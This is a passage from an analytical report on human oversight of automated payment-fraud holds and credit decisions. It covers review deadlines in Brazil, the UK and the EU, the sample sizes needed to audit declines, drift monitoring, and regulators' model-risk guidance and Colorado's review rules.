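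British banks have much longer to review a suspicious payment. *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* let them delay a payment when they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and need time to contact the customer or others. Under the Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), the bank must establish its grounds by the end of the first business day after it receives the order, and can then hold the payment until the end of the fourth. It may use the time only to find out whether it should make the payment, and must pay as soon as it knows that it should. A bank can't delay a payment just because it is unusual, since most people sometimes make unusual payments.

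Four days give the bank time to talk to the customer, which may be the most useful thing a person can do in a scam case. Firms told the Financial Conduct Authority that a customer who trusts the fraudster may pay through another bank if the first one refuses. An employee on the phone might change the customer's mind. The regulator thinks a bank that delays payments will probably need staff whom customers can reach in real time.

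*Regulation (EU) 2024/886 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) requires the recipient's bank to make the money from an instant payment available within ten seconds of the sender's bank receiving the order. Euro-area banks have had to let customers send these payments since 9 October 2025. A six-minute review takes too long, so software has to decide, and a person can only look at the case afterwards.

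| | Time for review | What the bank tells the payer | If time runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil (Pix) | 30 minutes on business days from 8:00 to 20:00, otherwise 60 | That it suspects fraud, and that she can cancel | The payment settles, according to Zeimarani and colleagues |
| UK | Until the end of the fourth business day after the order | The delay, the reason and what it needs from her, by the end of the next business day | The bank must have paid or refused |
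| EU (instant euro payments) | Ten seconds for the whole payment | Whether the money has arrived | Without confirmation from the recipient's bank, the payer gets her money back |

EU lawmakers had already encountered the base-rate effect in sanctions screening. Banks used to compare the names on every payment with lists of people whose assets the EU has frozen. The great majority of the matches were false, but banks could not verify them in time and rejected the payments. The EU now requires banks to check their own customers against these lists at least once a day, instead of screening each instant payment against them. Banks can't replace fraud checks on payments with checks on customers, because a genuine customer can still be paying a fraudster. But the regulation does shift some of the work to customers. Before they authorise a payment, the bank has to warn them if the recipient's name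 does not match the account, and they can set a limit on what they send.

Another option is to delay a whole class of payments, so no model has to pick out the suspicious ones. Under a Brazilian rule whose text appears on the legal news site Migalhas, firms must wait 24 hours after receiving a customer's funds before they transfer crypto-assets to certain foreign companies or to a wallet the customer controls herself. The delay also applies to honest customers who make these transfers.

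A bank can also review a payment when it arrives. Since November 2021, Brazilian banks have been able to block suspicious funds in the recipient's account for up to 72 hours, and must tell the recipient when they do, according to Mercado&Consumo. In PixSim, with no other checks in place, these blocks saved 15% of victims' money, more than twice as much as the official recovery procedure. A 72-hour block gives an analyst far more time than a 30-minute hold, but it may also keep an honest seller waiting for payment after handing over the goods.

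### Should an unreviewed payment go through?

In Brazil, a payment that nobody has reviewed by the deadline goes through, which benefits honest customers. Refusing unreviewed payments would stop more fraud, but it would also block legitimate payments because the bank lacked staff to review them. Which default does less harm depends on the number of false alerts for each fraud.

PixSim assumes that wrongly refusing a payment does harm worth R$50 plus 2% of the amount, or about R$80 for the average payment that analysts wrongly refused. The average accepted fraud claim in 2025 was R$1,975. On these figures, and ignoring any money that victims later recover, refusing all expired alerts would be cheaper if there were fewer than about 25 false alerts per fraud. In the example with 56 false alerts per fraud, letting the payments through is cheaper. PixSim's standard setting had at most 15, so refusing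 them might have been better, but the researchers did not test this. R$80 is also a poor estimate of the harm when the refused payment was a deposit on a flat, so a uniform default will be wrong for some customers, whichever option is cheaper on average.

### The cost of a wrong block

In the standard PixSim setting, the fixed rule led to 404 wrongly refused payments in 20 days. Analysts made 361 of those refusals and software made only 43, because the automatic blocks applied only to payments with the highest scores, most of which were fraudulent. Software can do far more damage with a poor model. In the worst case the researchers tried, the model gave so many payments the maximum score that the fixed rule blocked about 423,000 honest ones. Fraud and wrong blocks together then cost almost eight times the amount the fraudsters were trying to steal.

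Halving the team reduced wrong refusals from 404 to 127, because fewer alerts reached an analyst before they expired. Victims' losses more than doubled, but a bank that judged its fraud team by customers' complaints about blocked payments would still see the change as an improvement.

The bank also has trouble finding out which of its blocks were wrong. Victims will often complain about a fraudulent payment that the bank lets through, but the bank may never learn that a payment it stopped was honest unless the customer proves it. Lenders have the same selective labels problem with declined applicants.

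British law requires a bank that delays a payment to cover interest and charges that result directly from the delay, such as a late fee on a credit card, but not wider losses, such as a missed investment. Firms also warned the Financial Conduct Authority that a shop might assume a delayed payment had failed and keep the goods, although the money could still arrive days later.

Compensation rules can push a bank to block too many payments. Since October 2024, UK rules have required payment firms to reimburse victims of authorised payment scams, with the sending and receiving firms splitting the cost equally. A missed fraud may therefore cost the victim's bank half the payment, while a needless delay usually costs it no more than a late fee and the analyst's time. The Financial Conduct Authority expects firms to record the grounds for each delay, its length and whether they eventually made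 the payment. If a bank releases nearly all the payments it delays, those records would give reason to doubt that its grounds for suspicion are good enough.

The EU is about to move in a similar direction. Its planned Payment Services Regulation would require banks to monitor instant transfers in real time and would link failure to do so to refunds, according to Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*. A bank would also have to refund a customer tricked by a fraudster posing as the bank, if the customer promptly told the bank and the police. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) reports that this right does not cover investment or romance scams. Parliament has provisionally scheduled its vote for 14 December 2026, and the main refund rules would apply from about the end of 2028. A bank that has ten seconds to decide and must pay refunds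 for some of its mistakes has good reason to let its software refuse doubtful payments.

### Customers whom banks mark as fraudsters

The recipient of a suspicious payment can lose much more than that one transfer. Since 30 September 2025, a Brazilian bank that marks its own customer as involved in fraud, or accepts another bank's report about him, must reject every Pix payment he tries to send or receive, except refunds. Because Brazilians make billions of Pix payments a month, this is close to closing his account. Other banks can also see the fraud mark when their customers are about to pay him, so one bank's mistake can make payments to him look risky at other banks too.

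For the first year, the rules gave customers no specific way to challenge a fraud mark. Zeimarani and colleagues report that a resolution of 18 September 2026 requires a bank to have a well-founded suspicion to mark a customer and makes it responsible for its marks. A customer who contests a mark must get a decision within seven days. A mark otherwise lasts five years. But the provisions on notifying customers don't take effect until 1 February 2027, so until then some people may have a right to contest a mark they don't know about.

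Seven days is a realistic deadline for a person to read bank statements and call the customer, but it is a long time for someone who cannot receive his wages by Pix. The bank could reduce the harm by reviewing marks before they take effect, at least where the account has a long and ordinary history. Marks are far fewer than alerts and have much more serious consequences, so an hour of an analyst's time on each is easier to justify.

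The planned EU regulation would also have banks share information about suspected fraud. Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) notes that a bank would have to assess this information before using it in decisions about a customer relationship. Closing an account just because another bank has sent a warning would therefore be hard to defend. A customer shut out by software alone can also request human intervention under Article 22 of the GDPR, but the bank has a month to answer, and the customer could miss a rent payment in that time.

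### Software that sorts the alerts

Banks could use AI agents to look at alerts before analysts do. An agent might look up the recipient's account, compare the payment with the customer's earlier ones and write a summary, which is a fairly safe way to shorten handling time. If the agent also closes alerts that seem harmless, it releases payments that no person has examined, and each release is an automated decision.

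Suppose that in the first example an agent correctly closes 80% of the 5,000 false alerts and wrongly closes 10% of the 90 real ones (both rates are illustrative). The analysts then have about 1,080 alerts to review, of which 81 are frauds. Their work falls from 509 hours to 108 per million payments, and nine more frauds go through. Raising the model's threshold, as described earlier, would have reduced the workload to about the same level but caught only 70 frauds. With the agent, the bank therefore catches 11 more frauds per million payments than with the higher threshold, but only because the agent finds something that the first model missed. If the agent only rereads the same data, the bank may do just as well by raising the threshold, which costs nothing.

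Shorter reviews could help a small team. Three analysts who spend half as long on each alert can review as many alerts as six analysts working at the usual pace. In PixSim, going from three analysts to six reduced the fixed rule's losses from 32% of victims' money to 12%. A bank might see a similar gain if its analysts stayed as accurate while working from the agent's summaries, but no one has tested this in the simulator. Accuracy could fall because an analyst with 40 alerts waiting and a hold about to expire has a strong incentive to accept the summary without opening the file.

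Supervisors and firms both seem to expect people to stay involved. The Financial Conduct Authority wants firms to use new technology against fraud and to consider its results when deciding whether a payment is suspicious. But grounds for suspicion need an objective factual basis. An unusual payment is at first only a reason to ask more questions, and those may call for judgement. An AI agent's note that the recipient's account is three days old would help a bank meet that standard more than a risk score alone. Few firms in the Bank of England's 2026 survey expected to leave high-impact decisions to AI agents. Releasing a held payment can be such a decision, even if it seems routine to the bank, because a scam victim may permanently lose her savings.

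## Overseeing the system by samples and monitoring

A bank with ten seconds to decide on an instant payment cannot have a person examine it first, and a lender that declines 600,000 applications a year is unlikely to pay someone to read them all. People can still oversee the system as a whole. They can limit what the software decides alone, for example to loans below €10,000. They can also monitor its results, examine a sample of its decisions, and stop it if something goes wrong, as overseers of credit-scoring systems should be able to do under Article 14 of the AI Act.

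### How many cases to examine

For this purpose, an error is a decision that is based on false or missing information or breaks the lender's own rules. Declining the woman with the 15% risk does not count as an error, even if she would have repaid.

Suppose that a share p of the lender's declines contain an error. The chance that one randomly chosen decline has no error is 1 − p, and the chance that n of them all have none is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, the lender needs a sample large enough to bring that second figure down to 5%:

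n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The lender has to review 299 cases if 1% of declines contain an error, and 2,995 if 0.1% do. Dividing 3 by p gives almost the same answers.

At 15 minutes each, 299 reviews take about 75 hours and cost about $5,300. The sample size is the same for a lender with 600,000 declines a year as for one with 6 million, and it falls only to about 295 for the small lender with 12,000. That lender needed 60 hours a year to answer its 240 requests for review, so the sample would take more staff time than the requests.

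If the 299 cases contain no errors, the lender can be fairly confident that its error rate is below 1%. The rate could still be 0.5%, which would mean 3,000 people wrongly handled each year at the larger lender.

The formula also assumes that the reviewer catches every error in the cases she reviews. If she catches only half, the lender has to replace p with p ÷ 2, and needs 598 cases to detect an error rate of 1%.

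### Checking groups and estimating rates

A lender can learn little about small groups from a sample of 299. If recent immigrants make up 5% of declined applicants, the sample will include about 15 of them. If the error rate in that group is 1%, there is only about a one-in-seven chance that those 15 files will include an error. To check the group as thoroughly as the whole, the lender has to draw another 299 cases from that group alone.

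A lender with three products, two sales channels and four age bands has 24 combinations to check. Checking each one separately takes 7,176 cases, which is a year's work for 1.4 reviewers and costs about $127,000. Even then, if every combination had an error rate of 1%, the lender would have only a 29% chance of finding at least one error in each of the 24. To raise that chance to 95%, it would need 612 cases from each combination.

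Finding an error is also much easier than measuring how common errors are. A lender that finds one error in 299 cases could have a true error rate anywhere between about 0.01% and 1.85%. With 600,000 declines, that is somewhere between 50 and 11,000 people a year. To estimate a rate within a margin of m at 95% confidence, it needs roughly

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ m²

Estimating a rate near 1% with a margin of error of half a percentage point requires a sample of 1,522 cases. Halving the margin requires four times as many.

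Comparing two groups takes even more cases, because both estimates are uncertain. The number of cases in the last row of the table gives the lender an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

| What the lender wants to know | Cases | Hours at 15 minutes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there an error that affects 10% of declines? | 29 | 7 | $500 |
| Is there an error that affects 1%? | 299 | 75 | $5,300 |
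| Is there an error that affects 0.1%? | 2,995 | 749 | $52,900 |
| What is the error rate, if it is near 1%, to within half a point? | 1,522 | 381 | $26,900 |
| Is the error rate 2% in one group and 1% in another? | 4,630 | 1,158 | $81,700 |

The lender in the worked example can afford all of these samples. The small lender would pay the same for them but has a fiftieth of the applications, so it would probably have to settle for a sample that finds only fairly common errors.

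### The samples that mortgage lenders draw

American mortgage lenders already check their work by sampling, because the companies that buy their loans require it. One such buyer is Fannie Mae, a government-backed company. Its *Lender Post-Closing Quality Control Review Process* (2026) requires a lender to select a random sample of its recent loans at least once a month and review the full file of each loan in the sample.

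The lender can review 10% of its loans or draw a statistical sample with 95% confidence and a precision of 2%. The statistical sample covers six months, so presumably the six months of results combined must reach that precision. If about 5% of a lender's loans have defects, the formula above gives a sample of 457 loans, or about 76 a month. A lender that makes 760 loans a month would review the same number under either method.

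A larger lender, with 10,000 loans a month, would review 1,000 of them under the 10% method. If a full review takes four hours, about as long as the mortgage association's figures imply for underwriting a closed loan, the lender would need 38 reviewers, compared with three for the statistical sample. If the lender's defect rate is steady, the statistical sample also stays the same size when lending booms, as Mortgage FAQs (2021), a compliance blog, points out. The lender therefore does not have to hire more quality-control staff.

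Fannie Mae requires separate reviews of the loans a lender makes itself and those it acquires from others. If each set has to reach the 2% precision on its own, a lender with both needs about twice as many reviews.

In these reviews, Fannie Mae requires the lender to verify the information behind the underwriting decision and confirm that the file supports it. According to Mortgage FAQs, this includes re-verifying all the data used to qualify the borrower and assessing the home appraisal. Such a review is much closer to examining the "primary evidence" in Colorado's law than to looking at a summary screen.

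A lender must also examine suspicious loans, such as those where the borrower defaulted soon after closing. These targeted reviews can't replace the random sample, because they don't show how common defects are in the lender's other loans. In a summary of rule changes, Fannie Mae (2025) tells lenders to use targeted samples for elevated risks found in the random sample, and to report quality-control results to management every month.

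The lender has 90 days from the month of closing to select the loans, review them, hear any rebuttal of the findings and report the results. Ninety days is reasonable for mortgages but slow for a lender whose software declines 11,500 people a week, because a fault could affect about 148,000 declines before a manager saw the report.

Fannie Mae's samples contain only loans that lenders made. It buys loans, so it has little reason to ask about applicants whom lenders turned away. A consumer lender could use the same procedure to review applications it declined, but it would be harder to verify an applicant's income after she has gone to another lender and has no reason to cooperate.

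### Errors that the reviewers miss too

A reviewer can examine a file carefully and still miss an error. If the German bank customer with the severance pay had applied online, his file would have shown no income, and declining him would have looked correct. The lender could review thousands of such files without learning anything about severance agreements.

To find errors like this, reviewers have to contact some of the applicants. If 40% of them answer, the lender has to try to reach 748 people to speak to 299. The people who answer may also differ from those who don't, for instance by being angrier or having more time.

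Reviewers also miss errors if they rely on the model's result, as some of the simulated fraud analysts did in the FiFAR tests. A lender can reduce this reliance by hiding the score and decision from reviewers and mixing some approved applications into the sample, so that reviewers have no result to confirm. The lender can then compare their decisions with the software's, though this takes longer than having reviewers check a decision already made.

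The lender can also estimate how many errors go unnoticed by having two reviewers examine the same files independently. Suppose one finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 12 errors are on both lists. The second reviewer found 12 of the first one's 20 errors, or 60%. If she also found 60% of all the errors, there are about 25 in total (15 ÷ 0.6). Together they found 23, so they probably missed two. But this estimate works only if the reviewers miss different things. If neither knows that a certain bonus counts as regular income, both will overlook every case that depends on it, and the estimate will be too low.

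A lender can also test its reviewers by adding files with known errors to the sample and counting how many they catch. This estimates the share of errors the reviewers notice, at least for the kinds of error the lender planted.

Mortgage lenders that pay an outside firm for these reviews have to check the firm's work. An older handbook, Fannie Mae's *Beyond the Guide*, says they must examine 10% of that work each month for missed or incorrect findings. It also advises that reviewers be independent of the staff who make the loans.

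### Approval rates, drift and later defaults

Software can watch every decision at almost no cost, so monitoring does not need a sample. It works best for sudden changes. The lender in the worked example receives about 19,200 applications a week and approves 40% of them. By chance alone, the weekly approval rate has a standard deviation of

√(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 19,200) ≈ 0.35 percentage points

and will almost always stay within three standard deviations, or about one point, of 40%. If it drops to 38%, something has changed. The small lender, with 385 applications a week, has to allow for swings of 7.5 points, so the same drop would tell it nothing. Unlike sampling, this kind of monitoring becomes more sensitive as a lender grows.

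A change in the approval rate does not show what caused it. The credit bureau may have sent incomplete data, or an advertising campaign may have attracted riskier applicants. Credit analysts use the word drift for gradual changes that make a model less reliable. One type is a change in the people who apply. To measure it, many lenders use the population stability index, which compares the share of applicants in each score band now with the share when the lender built the model:

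index = sum over all bands of (share now − share then) × ln(share now ÷ share then)

Suppose that 30% of applicants used to be low-risk, 40% medium and 30% high-risk, and that the shares are now 15%, 40% and 45%. The population stability index, which measures this shift, is 0.16. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 is unimportant and one above 0.25 is a reason to examine the model closely.

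The index can't detect another type of drift, in which the same data come to mean something different. For example, a short time in the current job may predict default less well after many people have changed jobs for higher pay. A lender can detect this drift by comparing predicted defaults with actual ones. If it approves 33,000 loans in a month and expects 6% to default, it should see about 2,000 defaults. If it sees 2,200, that is too many to attribute to chance, though the cause might be a recession. But if it takes a year to see which borrowers default, the software will have decided another million applications by then. Counting missed first payments gives an earlier warning.

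Lenders also have no repayment records for declined applicants (the selective labels problem), so a model can become unfairly strict without any increase in defaults. If a faulty data feed recorded every third applicant's income as zero, the model would decline many good borrowers, and those who got loans would repay as usual. A lender that watched only defaults might think the model was doing well. Tracking the approval rate, overall and by group, is a better way to detect this kind of error.

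Overrides can also point to a fault in the model. If reviewers start approving many more of the self-employed applicants whom the model recommended refusing, they may have noticed a type of income that it misses. A very low override rate alone does not show whether reviewers are rubber-stamping. The planted errors help detect this, because a reviewer who confirms every decision will also confirm the errors.

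### When to stop a model

A lender should decide, before any sign of trouble, what would make it suspend a model. Otherwise, the people who built the model and those whose bonuses depend on lending volume will be arguing about whether to suspend it while it continues to issue decisions. The table gives examples of signals and first responses.

| Signal | Possible cause outside the model | Possible fault | First response |
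|---|---|---|---|
| The approval rate falls sharply within a week | A campaign brought in riskier applicants | Missing data from the credit bureau | Hold declines until staff have checked the data |
| Approvals fall in one group only | More applicants from that group with high debts | A new variable that disadvantages the group | Return to the previous model version |
| Reviewers overturn many more declines | Applicants send better evidence | The model overlooks a type of income | Refer all applicants with that income to a reviewer |
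| More borrowers default than predicted | A recession | The data have lost their old meaning | Lower the risk cut-off and retest the model |

Setting the limits too tightly causes false alarms. With a limit of three standard deviations, a single weekly measure gives one false alarm about every seven years. If the lender also watches its 24 combinations of product, channel and age, it should expect about three a year. With a limit of two standard deviations, it would have more than 50 a year, and staff would soon stop investigating them. A lender could start an investigation when a measure stays outside the tighter limit for several weeks, and stop the model only when a measure crosses the wider one.

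The lender also needs a substitute for the suspended model. It receives about 2,700 applications a day, and a team of 20 reviewers can handle an average of about 280. Sending everything to reviewers would add more than 2,400 cases to the backlog every day. If the lender suspects errors only in the declines, it can hold those and leave automated approvals on. It could also return to an earlier model or use a short list of simple rules for a few days. In *Guideline E-23*, OSFI, Canada's financial supervisor, recommends keeping a retired model for a time as a benchmark or fallback. Its reasons for retiring a model include a severe failure, repeated breaches of monitoring limits and "excessive overrides".

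Stopping the model prevents further errors but does not help the people it has already declined. If 1% of 600,000 declines contain an error, a sample of 299 will on average include three of the 6,000 people affected. The other 5,997 do not know that the lender has found a problem. When the cause is a faulty data feed, the lender can use software to identify everyone it declined while the feed was faulty, rescore them with correct data and write to those who would now get a loan. Three weeks of declines is about 35,000 people, but software can rescore them all quickly, without any of them having to ask.

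This doesn't work for errors like the one about severance pay, because the lender's records don't show who had an agreement. The lender could write to older applicants who reported no current income and ask whether they expect a pension soon, but some will have borrowed elsewhere or given up by then. A lender that relies on samples therefore still needs to offer review on request to applicants whose problem it hasn't found, or can't find in its own data.

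### What supervisors expect

Bank supervisors treat most of this as model risk management, the work of preventing losses from wrong or misused models. On 17 April 2026, three US regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on the subject. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as SR 26-2, describes good practice in general terms and gives no sample size. Under the guidance, good practice includes comparing a model's output with what later happened, setting thresholds for acceptable performance, and considering whether to adjust or rebuild a model that crosses them. The experts who challenge a model should be independent and have enough standing in the bank to get it changed.

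They also do not penalise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they can act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance excludes simple calculations and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it, so a traffic light made entirely of if-then rules might not be covered.

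Generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI are also outside the scope of SR 26-2. The regulators call them "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave each bank to choose suitable controls. A bank would therefore have detailed principles for a conventional credit score but not for an AI agent that reads payslips and recommends a decision, although the agent may well be harder to test. KPMG reports that the regulators plan to request information about AI models, including these two types. The request was still only planned when the consultancy CRA published *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* in July 2026.

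In the EU, the *Guidelines on loan origination and monitoring* cover a loan from the application onwards. They were issued by the European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes common standards for bank supervision. When it announced the guidelines, the EBA said they clarified how banks should make credit decisions, including with automated models. Open Risk Manual's wiki page *Creditworthiness Assessment Model* summarises the part on models, under which banks should understand a model's data, assumptions and limitations, keep its inputs and outputs traceable, and have procedures for preventing bias and ensuring the quality of the output.

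The AI Act will require lenders to monitor high-risk systems, keep logs and report incidents. The EBA compared the Act with existing banking law and, according to the law firm Linklaters, found that these duties complement what banks must already do about risk management, records and computer failures. Regulation Tomorrow (2025) reports that the EBA saw no significant contradictions and no immediate need for new or revised guidelines, and that it planned to spend 2026 and 2027 helping national supervisors take a common approach. EU banks can therefore base their AI Act monitoring largely on existing systems, but lenders that are not banks may have more to do.

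Canada's guideline is more specific about what to watch and when to act. OSFI released it on 11 September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027 (Austin and Ariganello, 2026, *Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions New E-23 Model Risk Management*). It explicitly includes machine learning and applies to all federally regulated financial institutions, which should define thresholds for breaches, watch for drift, and have plans for a model that deteriorates or fails. A model that keeps learning from new data is harder to oversee, because the version that passed a review may not be the one making decisions a month later. In a letter accompanying *Guideline E-23*, OSFI tells institutions to set their own criteria for when such a model has changed materially.

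Singapore has gone furthest in covering new kinds of AI. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued final guidelines on 7 October 2026 that apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including generative AI and agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Institutions have until October 2027 to put oversight and risk management in place, and another year to add controls on individual systems. Those controls include testing, human oversight and monitoring, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. An institution that can't reduce the risk of an outside firm's AI to an acceptable level should consider limiting, suspending or replacing that AI. MAS plans to consult in 2027 on whether agents need additional guidance.

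The supervisors differ in whose losses they emphasise. SR 26-2 defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. Wrongly declining an applicant costs a bank only the profit on one loan, so a bank could follow the guidance closely and still give such errors low priority. MAS also considers harm to customers. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* reports that MAS wants stricter scrutiny of AI in credit decisions and particular attention to systems that may unfairly deny people financial products. To check for such denials, a lender would have to sample declined applications as well as approved loans.

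## What limited capacity implies for oversight rules

A lender that reviews a sample of its declined applications can find a fault in its software and fix it for later applicants. It still has to answer the applicant who asks for a review of her own case, and lawmakers have to decide what it owes her if it says it lacks the staff. One view is that the duty should be limited to what a lender can reasonably do. Another is that the lender chose to automate, so it should pay for reviewers or automate less. Some scholars doubt that requiring people to review decisions protects anyone, and would require the institution to prove that its oversight works.

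### Colorado's cost exception

Colorado's act limits the right to review to what is "commercially reasonable". The state's Department of Law partly explained that term in rules it adopted on 19 November 2026. According to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), the relevant factors include the potential harm to the consumer, the cost of the review, its technical feasibility and the availability of qualified staff. A lender that refuses a review on these grounds has to support its refusal with specific evidence.

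The state may not be able to enforce any of this for some time, because the AI company xAI is challenging the act in federal court. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that xAI had 28 days from the rules' adoption to ask the court to block the act, and that the attorney general cannot enforce it until 14 days after the court rules on that motion.

An earlier draft that the Colorado Attorney General (2026) published in August gives a better idea of how the exception might work in a single case. It listed seven factors, none decisive, including the lender's size and whether the outcome can be reversed. It also described two kinds of review. If the applicant's request points to a technical fault, the reviewer may correct the system and rerun the decision. If the system lacked important information or the case is atypical, the reviewer would probably have to consider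 the applicant's new evidence. The German bank customer with the severance agreement would have qualified for this fuller review.

A review under the draft rules might have given the woman with the 15% risk very little. In one of the draft's examples, a shop's software refuses a customer a store credit card at the checkout. The reviewer checks that the software worked, sees that the customer's credit score was below the card's threshold, and confirms the refusal without examining the underlying evidence. That takes a few minutes, and a lender could do most of it once for everyone it refused that day. But the customer learns little beyond what the refusal notice said, and the act defines the reviewer as someone who considers the available primary evidence. The department received more than sixty comments and revised the draft in October, according to Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT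 Rules* (2026), so the example shows its early thinking and may not match the final rule.

Lenders wanted more latitude. The American Fintech Council asked Colorado to consider the costs of human review at scale. In a letter titled *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology Act (SB 26-189) Rules* (2026), the American Financial Services Association (AFSA), which represents consumer lenders, argued that a shop cannot hold a sale open for the 45 days the August draft allowed for a review. If the reviewer then finds that the customer deserved a better offer, the sale has already closed on other terms. AFSA asked the state to accept a tested, monitored model combined with a way to request reconsideration afterwards, which many of its members already offer.

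In its letter, AFSA also asked the state to let reviewers use software that gathers documents. Under the August draft, reviewers were expected to be able to work without help from the automated system where feasible, according to the law firm Seyfarth. The request seems reasonable, since software that only finds the right payslip leaves the judgement to the reviewer.

The most concrete cost in the letter comes from one unnamed member, which estimated that it would need more than $200,000 and four to six months to comply for one type of employment decision. It makes 10 to 15 such decisions a year, so the first year would cost at least $13,000 per decision. But set-up costs like these do not grow much with volume. A lender with 600,000 declines a year would spend 33 cents per decline on the same $200,000. Two months earlier, AFSA's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology Act (SB 26-189)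 Pre-Rulemaking Comments* (2026) had warned that compliance would cost millions of dollars and could make credit scarcer and more expensive. Those comments also put the number of affected institutions in the thousands, so the cost to each could be modest.

A serious weakness of a cost exception is that the lender controls much of the cost. If it employs only two reviewers, qualified reviewers are scarce. If it doesn't store the data behind each refusal, someone has to reconstruct the case before reviewing it. The lender that has invested least in review would then have the best excuse for refusing it. Supporters of the exception can reply that the lender bears the burden of proof, and that a regulator can compare it with others of its size. If those lenders answer requests within two weeks and this one can't, it has shown only that it hired too few people.

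Whether a lender can reasonably refuse a review also depends heavily on what the regulator compares the cost with. Refusing a 15-minute review looks reasonable if the regulator compares its cost with the profit on a single $60 purchase, but much less so if the lender spreads the cost of its reviews over all its loans, at 53 cents per loan. The August draft listed the "marginal cost" of a review, which suggests the first comparison. Under that reading, lenders could refuse to review almost any small loan, including many whose reviews they could easily afford.

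### Whether overrides undermine equal treatment

AFSA also argued that human review could make lending less fair, because a tested model treats similar applicants alike. It said that a reviewer who must not default to the model's result is using unstructured discretion, a well-documented source of discrimination, and that routine overrides would make outcomes "less consistent and less auditable, not more fair".

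Several studies suggest that automated lending reduces discrimination, but a model can also repeat the same mistake consistently. Software that treats every severance agreement as no income, for example, makes the same error for everyone who has one. If a reviewer corrects the error for one man who asks, he is better off than others in his position who did not. The lender can remove that inequality by changing the rule for everyone, whereas refusing him a review would leave the mistake in place for all of them.

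A large lender can also test its reviewers for differences between groups, much as it tests its model. If its 12,000 requests came equally from two groups and about 40% succeeded, a gap of two percentage points between the groups' overturn rates would be too large to attribute to chance. Such a gap would give the lender reason to examine the reviews, but it would not prove discrimination, because one group may have sent better evidence. The small lender with 240 requests could detect only a gap of about 12 points or more, so it would have to rely more on reading its reviewers' reasons.

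AFSA's objection is somewhat at odds with its request, in the same letter, that Colorado count its members' existing reconsideration processes as human review. If those processes are compatible with fair lending, the danger depends on how a lender conducts reviews. The objection is stronger against a rule that makes staff second-guess a tested model in every case than against a right to review that perhaps 2% of declined applicants use.

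### Capacity as a choice

The EU's data protection authorities, by contrast, accept automation under a contract only if no less intrusive method would work. By this reasoning, a lender is short of reviewers because of its own choices about how many applications to accept, how many to automate and how many people to employ. If it can't review its decisions, it should automate fewer of them or hire more staff.

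The ICO gives an economic reason for this view. When automated decisions go wrong, the people affected, rather than the organisation using the software, often bear the consequences, such as delay, stress and unfair outcomes. Economists call this a negative externality. The ICO thinks clearer expectations, including timely human intervention, could make organisations bear more of these consequences themselves.

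In October, the American privacy organisation EPIC also joined the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay in urging Colorado to strengthen its draft rules. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment on the same draft, the graduate student Kerry Thornhill argues that people invited to appeal must also be able to identify the grounds of a decision and investigate what may be wrong. Better explanations could save reviewers time too, because a specific claim such as "this default belongs to someone with the same name" is much quicker to check than "please look again".

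If a rule forces lenders to automate less, though, they may lend less. At the American car lender that compared people with software, people judged risky loans worse. The cheapest loans also don't earn enough to cover much human work. A lender might stop offering them, or offer them only to applicants with long credit files, who rarely need a second look. Software that wrongly refuses an applicant harms her, but she may be no better off if nobody offers the loan.

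This is a good argument against requiring a person to decide every application, which would take 196 reviewers in the worked example, but a much weaker one against review on request, which would take 2.4. Review on request would still cost the instalment lender 53 cents per loan, or 18% of what it earns on a $60 purchase, and a surge in requests could wipe out its earnings. Supporters of a firm duty therefore have to say what a lender may do in a surge. The GDPR allows up to two more months for some requests, which limits the number of staff a lender needs but still requires it to do the work.

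### Who pays for a wrong decline

A wrong refusal costs the lender the profit on one loan, $200 in the earlier examples, while the applicant may lose a job she can't reach without a car. A lender that considers only its own loss will pay for too little review, even if its managers are competent and honest.

Whether a review is too expensive therefore depends on whose losses are counted. If only 5% of requests succeed, the lender spends $353 in reviewers' time for each borrower whose request succeeds. That is too much if the borrower would save only €50 in interest, even after adding the lender's $200 profit, but it is probably justified if she would otherwise lose her job.

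Reviewing decisions on request costs a small fraction of what automation saves. If the lender in the worked example spent 15 minutes of a reviewer's time on each of its million applications, it would pay about $17.6 million a year. Answering 12,000 requests costs $212,000, or 1.2% of that amount. If 20% of declined applicants asked for a review, the cost would be 12%.

Competition passes some of the lender's saving on to borrowers as lower prices, approved applicants get their money in minutes, and some small loans would not exist without software. But the people whom the software wrongly declines benefit least. If the lender adds 53 cents to the price of each loan, approved borrowers in effect pay for insurance that covers every applicant against a wrong refusal. Most people would probably accept that charge on a loan of several thousand dollars, since they don't know in advance whether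 they will be approved or wrongly declined.

### What regulators have priced

The ICO estimates that reading its new guidance on automated decisions will cost an organisation £111. It assumes that a manager who costs £35 an hour reads 14,184 words at 75 words a minute, which takes three hours and ten minutes. The ICO calls this a lower bound because several teams at a large firm would have to read the guidance. If each of the roughly 44,000 British businesses that use automated decisions read it once, the total would be about £4.9 million.

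The assessment doesn't estimate the cost of the reviews. It attributes the cost of handling people's requests mainly to the legislation, not the guidance. That is a fair reason to leave it out, but a lender can't use the result to plan its staff. At the same £35 an hour, a 15-minute review would cost £8.75, before allowing for holidays and idle time. A lender with 12,000 requests a year would spend £105,000 on reviews, almost 950 times the £111 cost of reading the guidance once.

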